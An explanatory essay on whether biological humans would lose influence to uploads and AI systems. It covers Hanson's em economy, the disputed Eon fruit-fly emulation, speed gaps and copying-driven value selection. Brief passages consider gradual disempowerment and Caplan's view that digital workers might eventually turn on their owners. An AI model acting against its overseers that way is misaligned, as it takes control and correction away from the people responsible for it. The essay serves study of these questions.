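# Would humans who do not upload lose their influence over the future?

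## What uploading is, and what being left behind would mean

Mind uploading is a proposed technology for copying a person's brain into software. The copy, called an upload, a whole brain emulation or an "em", would behave as that person would. Nobody has yet made an upload of a person, or even of a mouse. Economists and philosophers have argued for thirty years about what would happen if somebody did. The central claim in that debate is that if most of the world's thinking moves onto computers, people who stay biological will lose their influence over the future.

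Software runs faster on a faster machine, and anyone who has the file can copy it. A person who existed as software might therefore think faster than a biological human (someone who lives in an ordinary body and has not uploaded), and could be copied into a thousand trained workers without anyone raising or schooling a child. Both facts also apply to AI systems, so the debate needs a wider term than "upload". A digital mind is any mind that runs on a computer, whether an upload or an AI system, and that has, or is thought to have, welfare, meaning that its life can go well or badly for it.

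The economist Robin Hanson set most of the terms of the debate. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined neuroscientists who could model synapses and brain cells well enough to assemble a working brain, while having little idea how it works as a whole. He compared this to moving a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the programming language can do without understanding the program. He predicted that uploads would copy themselves until wages collapsed, and that biological humans could still end up richer if they owned enough of the economy.

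In 2016 Hanson expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em*, in which some biological humans live off their investments at the edge of an upload society. A guest writer in Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* found this too optimistic. Uploads clever enough to run the economy should also find a way to take that income, the writer argued, and biological humans would die out without some kind of welfare payment. Holden Karnofsky, who credits Hanson's book for much of his picture, widened the subject to "digital people" in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)*, on his blog Cold Takes. The term covers uploads and also stranger descendants of humanity. He expects that "humans as we know them" would no longer be the main force in a world that contained digital people.

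### Survival, comfort and influence

Hanson's investors and his critic's extinct humans have both been left behind, but in very different senses. A group that is left behind can lose at least three things, which are its survival, its standard of living, and its influence, meaning its ability to change how the future goes. Each loss can happen without the others, but people tend to treat them as one, perhaps because conquered peoples have often suffered all three at once.

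If the last generation of biological humans chose to have no children, lived well to the end, and left a constitution that digital minds went on obeying, biological humans would be extinct, but they would never have been poor and their decisions would still be shaping events. The men who drafted the United States Constitution are in a similar position. Living standards can also fall while a people survives and keeps its influence. In 1946, Britain began to ration bread, which it had not done even during the war, while it held a permanent seat and a veto on the United Nations Security Council.

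Hanson forecast that humans who do not upload would lose influence. He told his biological readers that with the right investments "You could stop working, yet get richer and richer". He also told those who did not want to become much-copied uploads to get used to leaving a "rich but marginalized lineage". Their descendants would be alive and wealthy but would make up a shrinking part of a world that other minds ran.

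The three losses are defined separately, and the guest writer's objection is a causal claim that people who lose their influence will then lose their income and eventually their lives. This may be right, because a group without influence keeps its property only as long as the groups with influence respect it. But the claim needs its own evidence and shouldn't be built into the definitions. People could also lose influence without being attacked, if they were replaced job by job and office by office, a process known as gradual disempowerment.

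### What would count as meaningful influence

One way to test whether a group has influence is to ask whether the outcome would have been different if the group had wanted something else. If digital minds like forests and keep them, humans who like forests will be pleased. But if the digital minds would have kept the forests whatever the humans wanted, the humans were lucky and had no influence over the outcome.

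Even a single letter to a newspaper might pass that test. People who worry about losing influence usually mean something more substantial, which could be defined in at least three ways.

**A veto** would let biological humans block certain decisions, however many digital minds favoured them. This power would not shrink as the number of digital minds grew. But humans could only use it to reject proposals, and they would have to understand a proposal in time to object. The veto would also work only if others obeyed it.

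The size of **a proportional share** depends on what it is proportional to. If it is population, eight billion biological humans among eight trillion digital minds would cast about 0.1% of the votes. Hanson noted in 1994 that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes once voters could copy themselves. If it is wealth, the share depends on how much people own and whether they can keep it. Either way, a small minority can receive its full proportional share and never decide anything.

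**Control over one's own territory.** Biological humans might govern the Earth, or part of it, and leave the rest to others. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean live roughly like this. India bans outsiders from landing, and the islanders run all their own affairs, but they have no say over the sea level around them or whether India keeps the ban. Karnofsky thinks digital people could live wherever computers can run, across the galaxy and beyond. If so, humans who governed only the Earth would have a say in almost nothing that happened, though many people might accept that.

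The timing of influence also matters. Karnofsky points out that whoever sets up a virtual environment for a community of digital people could write software that resets the community whenever certain things change, such as who holds power or which religion dominates. He uses the term "lock-in" for outcomes where an arrangement of power or values can no longer be changed. Biological humans who wrote the rules early might determine a great deal about the far future and then have no further say in it, like the childless generation with its constitution. It is not obvious whether that should count as keeping influence or as using it all at once. A claim that humans will lose influence therefore needs to specify which kind of influence, and from what date.

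### What it takes to make an upload

How urgent this question is depends partly on neuroscience. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into three capabilities: recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running a model of it in a real or virtual body.

The order matters to the person, because the brain is recorded while it is alive and mapped after death. Recording uses electrodes or fluorescent indicators that microscopes can read. To map the brain, technicians fix it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice. Software then traces the neurons from one slice to the next, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which. Modellers then give each neuron a rule for when to fire, use the live recordings to set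 the values that the wiring doesn't determine, and connect the model to a body so that it receives sensations and produces movement.

With these methods, people would have to choose between uploading and staying biological. Hanson expected some people to accept the destruction of their brains, and guessed that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people who had arranged to have their bodies frozen at death.

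Uploading a person takes more than imitating their behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an "emulation" only if it produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. They call a model that matches the outputs by any other means a "simulation". Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory, or report that there wasn't one. This matters for influence because an upload can keep pressing for what its original wanted, in situations the original never met, only if it has that person's reasons as well as their way of speaking.

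The effective data rate of neural recording has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published the first roadmap for the field. Researchers can now record activity across nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, or from about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. But no method has captured more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, spike by spike, in any species, even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302.

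Mapping has gone better, with the cost per neuron falling from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 a neuron, mapping a mouse brain with 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and a human brain with 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Both totals are probably too low, since mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

The main obstacle to modelling is a lack of data. Researchers very rarely have both recordings and a wiring map from the same individual, and most models leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open which biological details a faithful emulation needs. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem.

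The mouse is the next big target, and the estimated cost and time of mapping its brain have fallen quickly. According to the Asimov Press essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that the imaging would cost $200–300 million and the proofreading a further $7–21 billion. The imaging alone would have kept 20 electron microscopes busy for about five years, and the whole job would have taken up to 17. The essay now estimates about $100 million and five years. Three advances account for the change: a swelling polymer that enlarges brain tissue twentyfold so that light microscopes can image it, protein barcodes that give each neuron its own colour, and a Google program that proofreads the tracing automatically.

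Researchers cited by the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, are more cautious and expect a map of a mouse's brain to take another 10 to 15 years. Work so far covers little of that brain. Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* reports that in 2025 a project named MICrONS reconstructed a small region with just over 200,000 cells.

Estimates of when humans could be uploaded are little more than educated guesses. The Asimov Press author found the idea absurd in 2023 but now thinks the first human brain will probably run on a computer in the next few decades. The guest writer in Scientific American said it could take several decades, centuries, or longer. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) covered a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of data that scientists have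 yet to collect, and noted doubts about whether it would work or be useful.

### The disputed fruit fly

In March 2026 the chief executive of Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, announced that his company had already uploaded an animal. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, wrote that his team had taken the published connectome of a fruit fly's brain and used it to control a simulated body. In the accompanying video a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. The brain model had four ingredients:

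- the graph of which neurons connect to which
- the strength of each connection, estimated from the number of synapses
- a map of which neurons excite their neighbours and which inhibit them
- a simple rule by which a neuron builds up input, leaks some of it away, and fires when it reaches a threshold

Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy", without explaining in the post how anyone had scored it.

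Two days later, Eon Systems published a much more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. It runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds and reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body. It converts that activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom", moves the body for 15 milliseconds, and starts again.

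The leg movements came from controllers that earlier researchers had trained to imitate real flies. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each signal should affect the body. They described the visual activity as "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affected what the fly did. They also acknowledged that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing.

Neuroscientists rejected the word "upload" for several reasons, the most direct of which concerns the body. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, describes a "puppet effect", in which almost any signal from the brain model will look like behaviour when the body comes with its own walking routine.

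Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team demonstrated a version of the problem in *The digital sphinx*. They attached a network with the wiring of a roundworm to a virtual fly. A separate artificial network learned by trial and error to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, quoted in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, thought any random network might also produce a walking fly if it were connected to the body the way Eon connected its network.

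Peer reviewers for the journal eLife agreed with the warning from the sphinx experiment but noted that the team had not tried the obvious control, a random network in place of the worm's. Worms also move rhythmically, they added, so the worm's wiring might have helped produce the walking. The experiment still shows that a walking body is poor evidence of an emulated brain, but it doesn't show how much the fly's wiring contributed to Eon's demonstration.

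Better evidence on that point comes from the 2024 brain model that Eon reused. The model's makers predicted which neurons would make a fly extend its proboscis, then switched those neurons on with light in living flies, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. Some predictions held and some failed. So wiring carries information about behaviour, but how much is unclear.

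Critics also objected that Eon had released no scientific paper. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) reported that Shahab Bakhtiari, a neuroscientist at the University of Montreal, considered the technical post insufficient to support the claims. The most important objection for human uploading is that the model may not copy an individual. Carboncopies Foundation would class it as a generic model unless it carries the memories of one particular fly. Nobody has shown that Eon's fly kept anything the original had learned, and Andregg himself wrote that it cannot form long-term memories. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to describe it as a digital twin or an embodied model. It is therefore not an upload as this debate defines the term.

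The maps keep improving. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system, the largest brain map so far, with about 166,000 neurons. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* explains that it includes the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart to a spinal cord, which Eon's model lacked. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) reported that within days programmers had connected the map to the video games Doom and Super Mario 64. Flies have no circuits for playing Doom, so these demonstrations probably tell us more about the programmers' interfaces than about flies.

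Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. But even the optimistic Asimov Press estimate is five years just to map the brain.

### Keeping up with AI, and which comes first

Andregg wants uploads because he assumes artificial superintelligence will arrive and thinks the open question is who will get to participate in it. He argues that a good upload would feel like you, be free from illness and death, and be editable. It could run faster than real time, since transistors are a billion times faster than neurons, and so keep up with AI. It would also be aligned with your values from the start because it would have your memories and moral intuitions.

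As hardware improves, uploads may well think faster than people one day, but the speed of a single transistor is a poor guide to when. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. The Asimov Press essay gives the speed as 1/120th of real time, so the five minutes they simulated took about ten hours. Even then, the simulation was simpler than a real brain, with a wiring diagram extrapolated from a coarse MRI scan and five to ten times fewer connections per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the main hardware limits at mammalian scale are memory and the links between chips, which faster transistors would not remove.

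An "editable" upload may also not stay "aligned", since one that had to rewrite itself repeatedly to compete with AI systems might not keep the values it started with. And the argument doesn't help people who stay biological. If anything, it assumes that they will fall behind and is a reason for them to upload.

Timing may be the larger difficulty. Hanson's 1994 essay was explicitly about a world in which uploads arrive before human-level AI, because he thought designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks anyone would ever face. In *The Age of Em*, a later talk with the same title as his book, he described asking AI researchers with at least 20 years in the field how far it had come in that time. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, getting there would take another two to four centuries.

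Few people in the field now assume there will be no acceleration. Andregg bases his case on superintelligence. The Asimov Press author took up brain emulation in the hope of making AI safer, but has become less sure that it can help because AI is developing so fast. Karnofsky reverses Hanson's order, expecting that advances in AI this century could quickly lead to digital people. On that view, the first digital minds would be AI systems, and any uploads would follow with their help.

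Much of the argument about influence still applies if AI arrives before uploads. AI systems are also software, so whatever follows from speed and easy copying applies to them too. Other parts of the argument depend heavily on which kind of digital mind arrives first.

Who is at risk depends on whether uploading or AI systems come first. In Hanson's scenario, at least some of the biological humans are people who declined to upload or whom nobody wanted to copy. If AI systems come first, no one can upload, and everyone might lose influence.

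Uploads would also differ from AI systems in their values. Early uploads would be particular people with families, savings and old friends among the living. Hanson's case for peace between uploads and humans relies on such ties. He wrote that short people do not rise up and kill tall people partly because some of their best friends are tall. AI systems would have no such past, and their goals would depend on what developers had managed to train into them.

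Income would also flow differently. An upload earns its own wages, even if it owes much of them to whoever lent it money for hardware. Hanson thought that having loyal human-level AI systems would be more like owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as oneself, so there would be hardly any point in working. Biological humans who owned such systems might gain more from AI than from uploads if the systems stayed loyal and ownership was widely spread, but neither condition is safe to assume.

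Hanson wrote that the upload era would end once human-level AI became available on competitive hardware, and that many of the consequences he had described might then no longer apply. If such AI arrives before uploads do, that era may never begin. His predictions about how uploads would live would then be irrelevant, but his account of how cheap, copyable workers affect the people who compete with them would apply to AI systems.

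## Speed: what happens when one side thinks a thousand times faster

Human brains all run at about the same speed, but a program runs as fast as its hardware allows. A digital mind's speed-up factor is the number of years it experiences in one calendar year. Multiplying calendar time by that factor gives subjective time, which is time as the mind experiences it:

subjective time = calendar time × speed-up factor

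In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said a typical upload would think 1,000 times as fast as a biological human. At that speed, an upload would experience about 2.7 years in one calendar day and 4,000 years in a president's four-year term. While a biological human slept for eight hours, the upload would experience about eleven months.

### How fast a mind could run

Neurons are much slower than electronic circuits. According to *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, signals travel along nerve fibres at 0.5 to 120 metres per second. Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, or one million to 300 million times faster. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second.

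Nobody knows how many of those switching cycles a computer would need to work out whether one simulated neuron fires. If it needed 10,000, an upload could run about a million times faster than a brain. For an upload to run 1,000 times faster, the computer could use up to about 13 million cycles. Hanson adds that the maximum speed would be lower if energy and cooling were expensive.

Existing simulations reach high speeds only when they are small. BrainScaleS-2, a research chip whose analogue circuits imitate neurons, runs 1,000 times faster than biology, according to *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022), but it has only 512 neurons. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reported a record 22.7 times real time for a standard model of one square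 millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons. The human-sized simulation at Fudan University ran 120 times slower than real time, so it would need to be 120,000 times faster to run at 1,000 times real time. These projects used different hardware and different model neurons, so their speeds don't form a single trend.

In Schöfmann's test, calculating what each neuron did took the smallest share of the time. Moving signals between processors and looking up which neurons should receive them took longer. When the team used eight chips instead of four, the simulation slowed to 15.6 times real time at best.

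That result complicates Hanson's estimate of what speed would cost. He argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that thinking twice as fast should cost about twice as much, up to perhaps a million times human speed, because the brain does so much of its work in parallel. The same money would then rent a thousand uploads at human speed or one upload at a thousand times human speed. The fast one might even be slightly cheaper, because a faster mind needs more computing power but about the same amount of memory, as AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* points out. But if extra chips spend their time waiting for each other, speed will cost more. Schöfmann's model was small enough to fit on four chips, and a whole brain might make better use of extra hardware, or might have worse delays in communication between chips.

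Heat is the other constraint. Hanson's original essay, in Extropy (1994), worked out an example using computers made of nanometre-scale mechanical parts, which nobody has built. An upload could have a human-shaped body about 7 mm tall, with its brain inside its head, and think and move about 260 times faster than a person. It could move that fast because smaller bodies can move proportionally faster, and 7 mm is about 1/260 of human height. This upload would use about 16 watts, slightly less than a human brain, but would have to shed that heat from a body the size of an ant. Hanson wrote that it "would glow like Tinkerbell in air", or might live underwater to keep cool.

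Hanson imagined billions of these uploads in one high-rise building, if it had enough power and cooling. One billion would draw 16 gigawatts, roughly the output of 16 large nuclear reactors. In *The Age of Em* he expects cooling pipes to take up about half the volume of an upload city.

Hanson settled on a factor of 1,000 more because of career length than hardware. He thinks minds grow inflexible with experience, so an upload might have about a subjective century of useful work. He also expects the economy to double every month, changing many jobs as it grows. He explained in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that a typical office worker would run fast enough to fit a whole career into one doubling. At a factor of 1,000, a month is about 83 subjective years.

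### How slowness costs influence

Suppose two firms run by uploads are negotiating over a river that both want for cooling, and a biological human who owns land downstream wants a say. The uploads exchange a new draft every subjective hour, or every 3.6 seconds of clock time. In the ten minutes the landowner takes to read one draft, the uploads experience about a week and exchange more than 160 others, so he ends up objecting to terms they have already replaced.

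If he goes to bed, he may wake to find that the firms signed the contract months ago in their time, and that other firms have made plans around it. Reopening it would now hurt people who had nothing to do with the original dispute. He could hire a fast upload to follow the talks for him, but he would have to rely on its judgement about which drafts mattered, because he could not read enough of them to check.

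Hanson expects organisations to reward speed for similar reasons. A faster mind can out-think its opponents in a negotiation, so the people at the top of a hierarchy would tend to be the fastest. He suggests one very fast upload might do the work of the top thousand managers in a large firm. He also thinks weighting votes by speed would work better than giving every upload one vote. If biological humans voted under that system, each would have a thousandth of a typical upload's voting weight.

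According to a passage from *The Age of Em* reproduced by Econlib, biological humans could still phone uploads, email them or meet them in virtual reality, but only at human speed. Humans could watch recordings of fast events but not take part in them.

People would struggle with a gap much smaller than a thousandfold. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider AI compressing a century of technological change into ten years while people went on thinking at their usual speed. They compare this to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If events had run ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour deadline would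 have led to a much riskier decision. At a thousand times faster, people would have been awake for one minute a day, and the crisis would have lasted 19 minutes.

However, Hanson expects uploads who often talk to humans to run at close to human speed, which would be cheap. These uploads would be pleasant for humans to deal with, but they would learn of fast events as late as the humans did.

A slow party can also gain from being slow if the others need its consent. If the landowner legally had 30 days to object, the firms would have to wait 82 subjective years, and they might offer him a lot of money to answer sooner. They would also have a strong motive to get the law changed.

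### What stays slow

The gap between fast uploads and biological humans might open slowly, partly because faster thinking doesn't speed up physical processes. Concrete, for example, takes about four weeks to reach its intended strength. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than particle physics or drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. Fast minds would spend a lot of subjective time waiting for results. Many uploads would also have no reason to be fast. An upload steering a supertanker needs only to keep up with the ship. In 1994 Hanson thought early uploads would gain little from extra speed, because most of their colleagues would be biological and most machinery would still suit human reaction times.

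Distance is a harder limit. Light takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel 15 km and back. To an upload running 1,000 times faster than a human, that feels like a tenth of a second, which is about a human reaction time. Hanson therefore says uploads at that speed must be within 15 km of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. A reply from New York to London would take at least 37 subjective seconds, and one from the Moon about 43 minutes. A seven-month flight to Mars would feel like nearly 600 years. Hanson concludes that uploads would crowd into a few dense cities and mostly stay out of space.

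Speed matters most in work that consists of thinking and talking, such as contracts, software, finance and planning. Power stations, mines and armies would change more slowly, so biological humans would have some chance to see those changes coming and respond.

Humans who do not upload would still be at a disadvantage even when physical processes take equally long for both sides. In chess, a player with a thousand minutes per move will usually beat a player with one minute, although their pieces take the same time to cross the board. While concrete cures for 28 days, a planner who thinks a thousand times faster has 77 subjective years to think about what to build next. Some of that time would be wasted, because thinking cannot replace experimental results, and a planner with no new information will eventually run out of useful thoughts.

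### Would the economy speed up too?

If the physical economy also accelerated, humans would lose much of the protection that slow construction gives them. Hanson's monthly doubling would multiply output by 4,096 in a year. If a parliament took a year to pass a safety law for ten chip factories, there might be about 40,000 of them by the time it finished.

Hanson bases this forecast mainly on the idea that factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines. Today, factories can quickly build more machines, but raising and training more people to use them takes about twenty years. He says fast thinking by itself should not raise growth much.

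He estimates the rate in two ways. One starts from a 3D printer that can print half its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. The other estimate comes from history. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, the growth rate rose more than fifty-fold when foragers took up farming, and again with industry. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.

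Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, called this the book's "single craziest claim" in a review for Econlib (2016). He argued that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow growth, including zoning, regulation and shortages of natural resources. If uploads were bad at any essential task, he added, biological humans would have to do it at their usual pace. He said he would be amazed if uploads even doubled the world's growth rate. In a second Econlib post, he said that the world economy would never double in a year, whatever happens with AI.

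Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that people could have used the same argument to rule out farming and industry. He wrote that obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. They would have a strong incentive to do so again, he argued, because the first city or country to remove its obstacles might dominate the world.

Caplan next replied to Hanson that monthly doubling requires people to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", since faster change runs into more obstacles. He put the chance of this happening at no more than one in a million, even if uploads arrived. He predicted that at least 95 per cent of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him, though he did not cite a survey.

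Some of Caplan's readers disagreed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, asked which part of the infrastructure could never be doubled in a year by any technological advance. He suggested that molecular machines or advanced protein engineering could double it that fast. Another reader, Elias Hakansson, pointed out that an upload needs only hardware, electricity and a building with a network connection.

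Caplan's "never" seems too strong. Bacteria can copy themselves in less than an hour, so no law of physics prevents production from growing quickly. But Hanson's evidence for a month is weak. Such a printer cannot make its own motors or electronics, and an upload economy would need chips above all. A new chip factory currently takes years to build. Two earlier jumps are also very little data for predicting the size of a third.

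Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, take a position between the two. They considered nine objections to the idea that AI could make growth about ten times faster, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They found that none decisively ruled it out, but thought that nobody should be highly confident in it. Hanson, as quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, puts the economy's present doubling time at 15 years. Growth ten times faster would mean a doubling about every 18 months.

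The table uses these rates to show how large the economy would be, compared with its starting size, after a year spent passing a law and after a four-year term of office.

| Forecast | Doubling time | After one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present growth | 15 years | 1.05 times | 1.2 times |
| Twice as fast, which would amaze Caplan | 7.5 years | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| Ten times as fast, which Erdil and Besiroglu find plausible | 18 months | 1.6 times | 6 times |
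| Hanson's upload economy | 1 month | 4,096 times | 280 trillion times |

The last figure is absurd, and Hanson doesn't predict it. He expects the upload era to last only a year or two before something else replaces it, so a single president might be in office for all of it.

In the middle two cases, a legislature could roughly keep up with the economy's growth. That would not help the landowner, because uploads could out-negotiate him even in an economy that grew at 5 per cent a year. But slower growth would weaken Hanson's reason for choosing a speed of 1,000 times human. If the economy doubled every 18 months, an upload could fit an 83-year career into one doubling by running about 55 times faster than a human. Competition between negotiators might still push some of them to much higher speeds.

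### Slow institutions with power over fast ones

Caplan also doubts that being slower would make humans lose control. He compares biological humans to the shareholders of General Motors, who don't assemble cars, and to chief executives, who can't follow everything their staff do but are "ultimately in control". Hanson replied in a comment under the first review, asking his readers to consider how much control shareholders really have over public companies.

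Slower decision-makers have some influence over faster ones. Shareholders typically vote once a year, while managers make thousands of decisions in between, but a majority of shareholders can replace the board. Courts may take years to rule on a decision a company made in an afternoon. Americans last amended their Constitution in 1992, and officials still follow clauses from 1787.

These arrangements work partly because the slow party decides only a few large questions. It also needs a way to stop events or undo them. A judge can order a company to halt a merger until the court has ruled, or make it pay damages afterwards. Other people also have to respect the slow party's decisions, as a bank does when it stops accepting a director's signature after shareholders dismiss that director.

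But shareholders, judges and managers all think at the same speed. A shareholder who suspects fraud can spend a month on the accounts and understand roughly what the managers did in a month. If the managers thought 1,000 times faster, the shareholder would have to go through 83 years of decisions for every month.

Financial markets are a closer comparison, because trading programs already act much faster than the people who supervise them. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. An automatic five-second halt in one futures market helped stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices. People kept control because they had set up the halt beforehand and because trades are easy to cancel, unlike the felling of a forest or the release of a secret.

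Somebody also has to enforce the halt. In a fast economy, the bank clerks, police officers and court staff would probably need to be digital minds to keep up, and the shareholders' vote would then take effect only if these minds were willing to act on it. Caplan thinks humans would stay in charge because they would copy only the most docile people. If uploads kept ordinary human motives, he expects they would eventually turn on their owners, since even a small risk in each generation adds up when generations pass quickly.

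## Copying: how digital minds could outnumber people and change in values

Generations of uploads could pass quickly because uploads have no childhood. A copy of an uploaded lawyer would know everything the original knew when the copy was made, and could start work the same day. In a 1994 essay in Extropy, Hanson treats this as the most dramatic thing about uploads, both for biological humans and for uploads.

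### How one lawyer could become ten thousand

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job and her spouse, and the copy would start with nothing. She might agree if she thought the copy would find its life worth living, which depends largely on what it could earn. If lawyers earned much more than an upload costs to run, a lender could pay for the copy's hardware, and the copy could repay the loan and still be glad to exist.

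Many uploads, perhaps most, would refuse such an offer. But the few who accepted could keep copying themselves as long as the work paid. Each copy would add to the supply of lawyers and lower their wages, until wages fell to the least that the most willing upload would accept. By then, a large share of contract lawyers would be copies of that upload.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose clients spend $200 million a year on contract lawyers, however many there are, and the lawyers share it equally:

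wage = total spending ÷ number of lawyers

Suppose 1,000 human lawyers each earn $200,000 a year, and an upload can do the same work for $20,000 a year in hardware, energy and cooling. The first copy lowers everyone's wage by about $200 but earns almost $180,000 more than it costs. The original therefore loses very little by agreeing to be copied, and the lender who funds the copy makes a large profit.

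At 4,000 lawyers, the wage is $50,000. If that is the least a human lawyer can live on, the human lawyers leave the profession. Copying continues until the wage equals the running cost, which happens at 10,000 copies ($200 million ÷ $20,000). Economists call a wage this low a subsistence wage, because it only just covers the worker's upkeep.

Higher demand would not raise the wage. If cheap legal work attracted enough new clients to increase total spending tenfold, there would be 100,000 copies, each still earning $20,000. If hardware became ten times cheaper, the wage would fall to $2,000.

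Uploads could enter professions that none of them had practised before. Hanson told io9 that the wage for any job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus each copy's share of the cost of training one upload, plus whatever it took to get two good uploads to compete for the work. If training cost $1 million, it would add only $100 per copy when spread over 10,000 copies. He thought janitors would be safe for longer than programmers because early uploads would lack good bodies.

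People who lost jobs to machines have found other work because machines were bad at most of what people do. Hanson told MIT IDE that uploads would be different because they closely resemble humans. If they were better than humans at any one job, they would probably be better at almost all jobs. He expects total wealth to rise while wages fall, so biological humans would depend on what they owned.

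### Which minds would multiply

Hanson admits that few people who would make productive uploads would work for their bare upkeep today. If values stayed as they are, copying might stop well before wages fell that far. But he expects values to shift, because only uploads who accept such wages would multiply. After enough rounds of copying, most uploads would descend from someone who accepted, so the typical upload's values would differ from today's even if no individual's values had changed.

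Selection of this kind also acts on biological humans, but slowly. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group who averaged nine children per family for a century. Suppose a group like that began as one person in a million, everyone else had two children per family, and no child ever left the group. The group would take about nine generations, or 230 years, to become half the population. A lineage of uploads that began as one in a million and doubled every month relative to the others would reach half in 20 months.

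Many children reject their parents' beliefs, but a copy begins with exactly the values of its original, so selection among uploads would lose much less of its effect in each generation. Lenders would speed up this selection by favoring borrowers likely to repay, who Hanson thought would be capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". Uploads could also do the selecting themselves. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky suggests that someone might make hundreds of copies to try different ways of learning a skill, then keep the most successful copy and multiply it.

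Exact copying also limits how far selection can go, because it adds no new variety. Hanson thought that once the descendants of the most willing originals had filled the population, values could change only as fast as they drift with age or adapt to extreme circumstances. That might be slow, unless someone experimented on copies with drugs or torture, restarting from the same saved mind each time. He didn't advocate such experiments but expected someone to try them if they worked.

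Hanson expects the winning lineages to be those that earn the highest long-term return on their investments, including investments in leisure. Willingness to work cheaply is only part of this. Uploads who made copies just because they liked company would multiply for a while and then run short of money. So he predicts that uploads would give up every pleasure that doesn't pay for itself, but not that they would be as poor as possible. They would probably give up having children, since a new adult copy would be cheaper than a child and immediately useful.

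Attitudes to death would change too. A copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs a third of the hardware of one that also rests for 16 hours. In the example, the cost of a year's legal work would fall from $20,000 to about $6,700, and lawyers who insisted on resting after work could not match that price. Hanson thinks some people would regard the end of such a copy as not much worse than forgetting a party because they had been too drunk, and copies of these people would take over the work.

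He adds that a copy could retire to a slow life instead of ending. At a thousandth of human speed, it would need about a thousandth of the hardware. But a job done by a new copy each day would produce 365 retired copies a year, and after eleven months they would together use as much hardware as the copy at work. Employers who paid for retirement would therefore be at a growing disadvantage unless the retired copies ran even slower.

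Caplan thinks Hanson doesn't follow his own argument far enough. On Econlib he wrote that he would expect employers to copy "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". In a later post, Econlib (2016), he wrote that uploads chosen this way would differ only modestly from AI systems in practice, and that it was silly to discuss their love lives and religion. Hanson expects uploads to remain psychologically human, with friendships and office politics. Both could be partly right, since an obsessive worker can still fall in love. But if employers can choose from billions of people, they can probably find some who are very capable and very odd, and whose wishes are a poor guide to what most people want.

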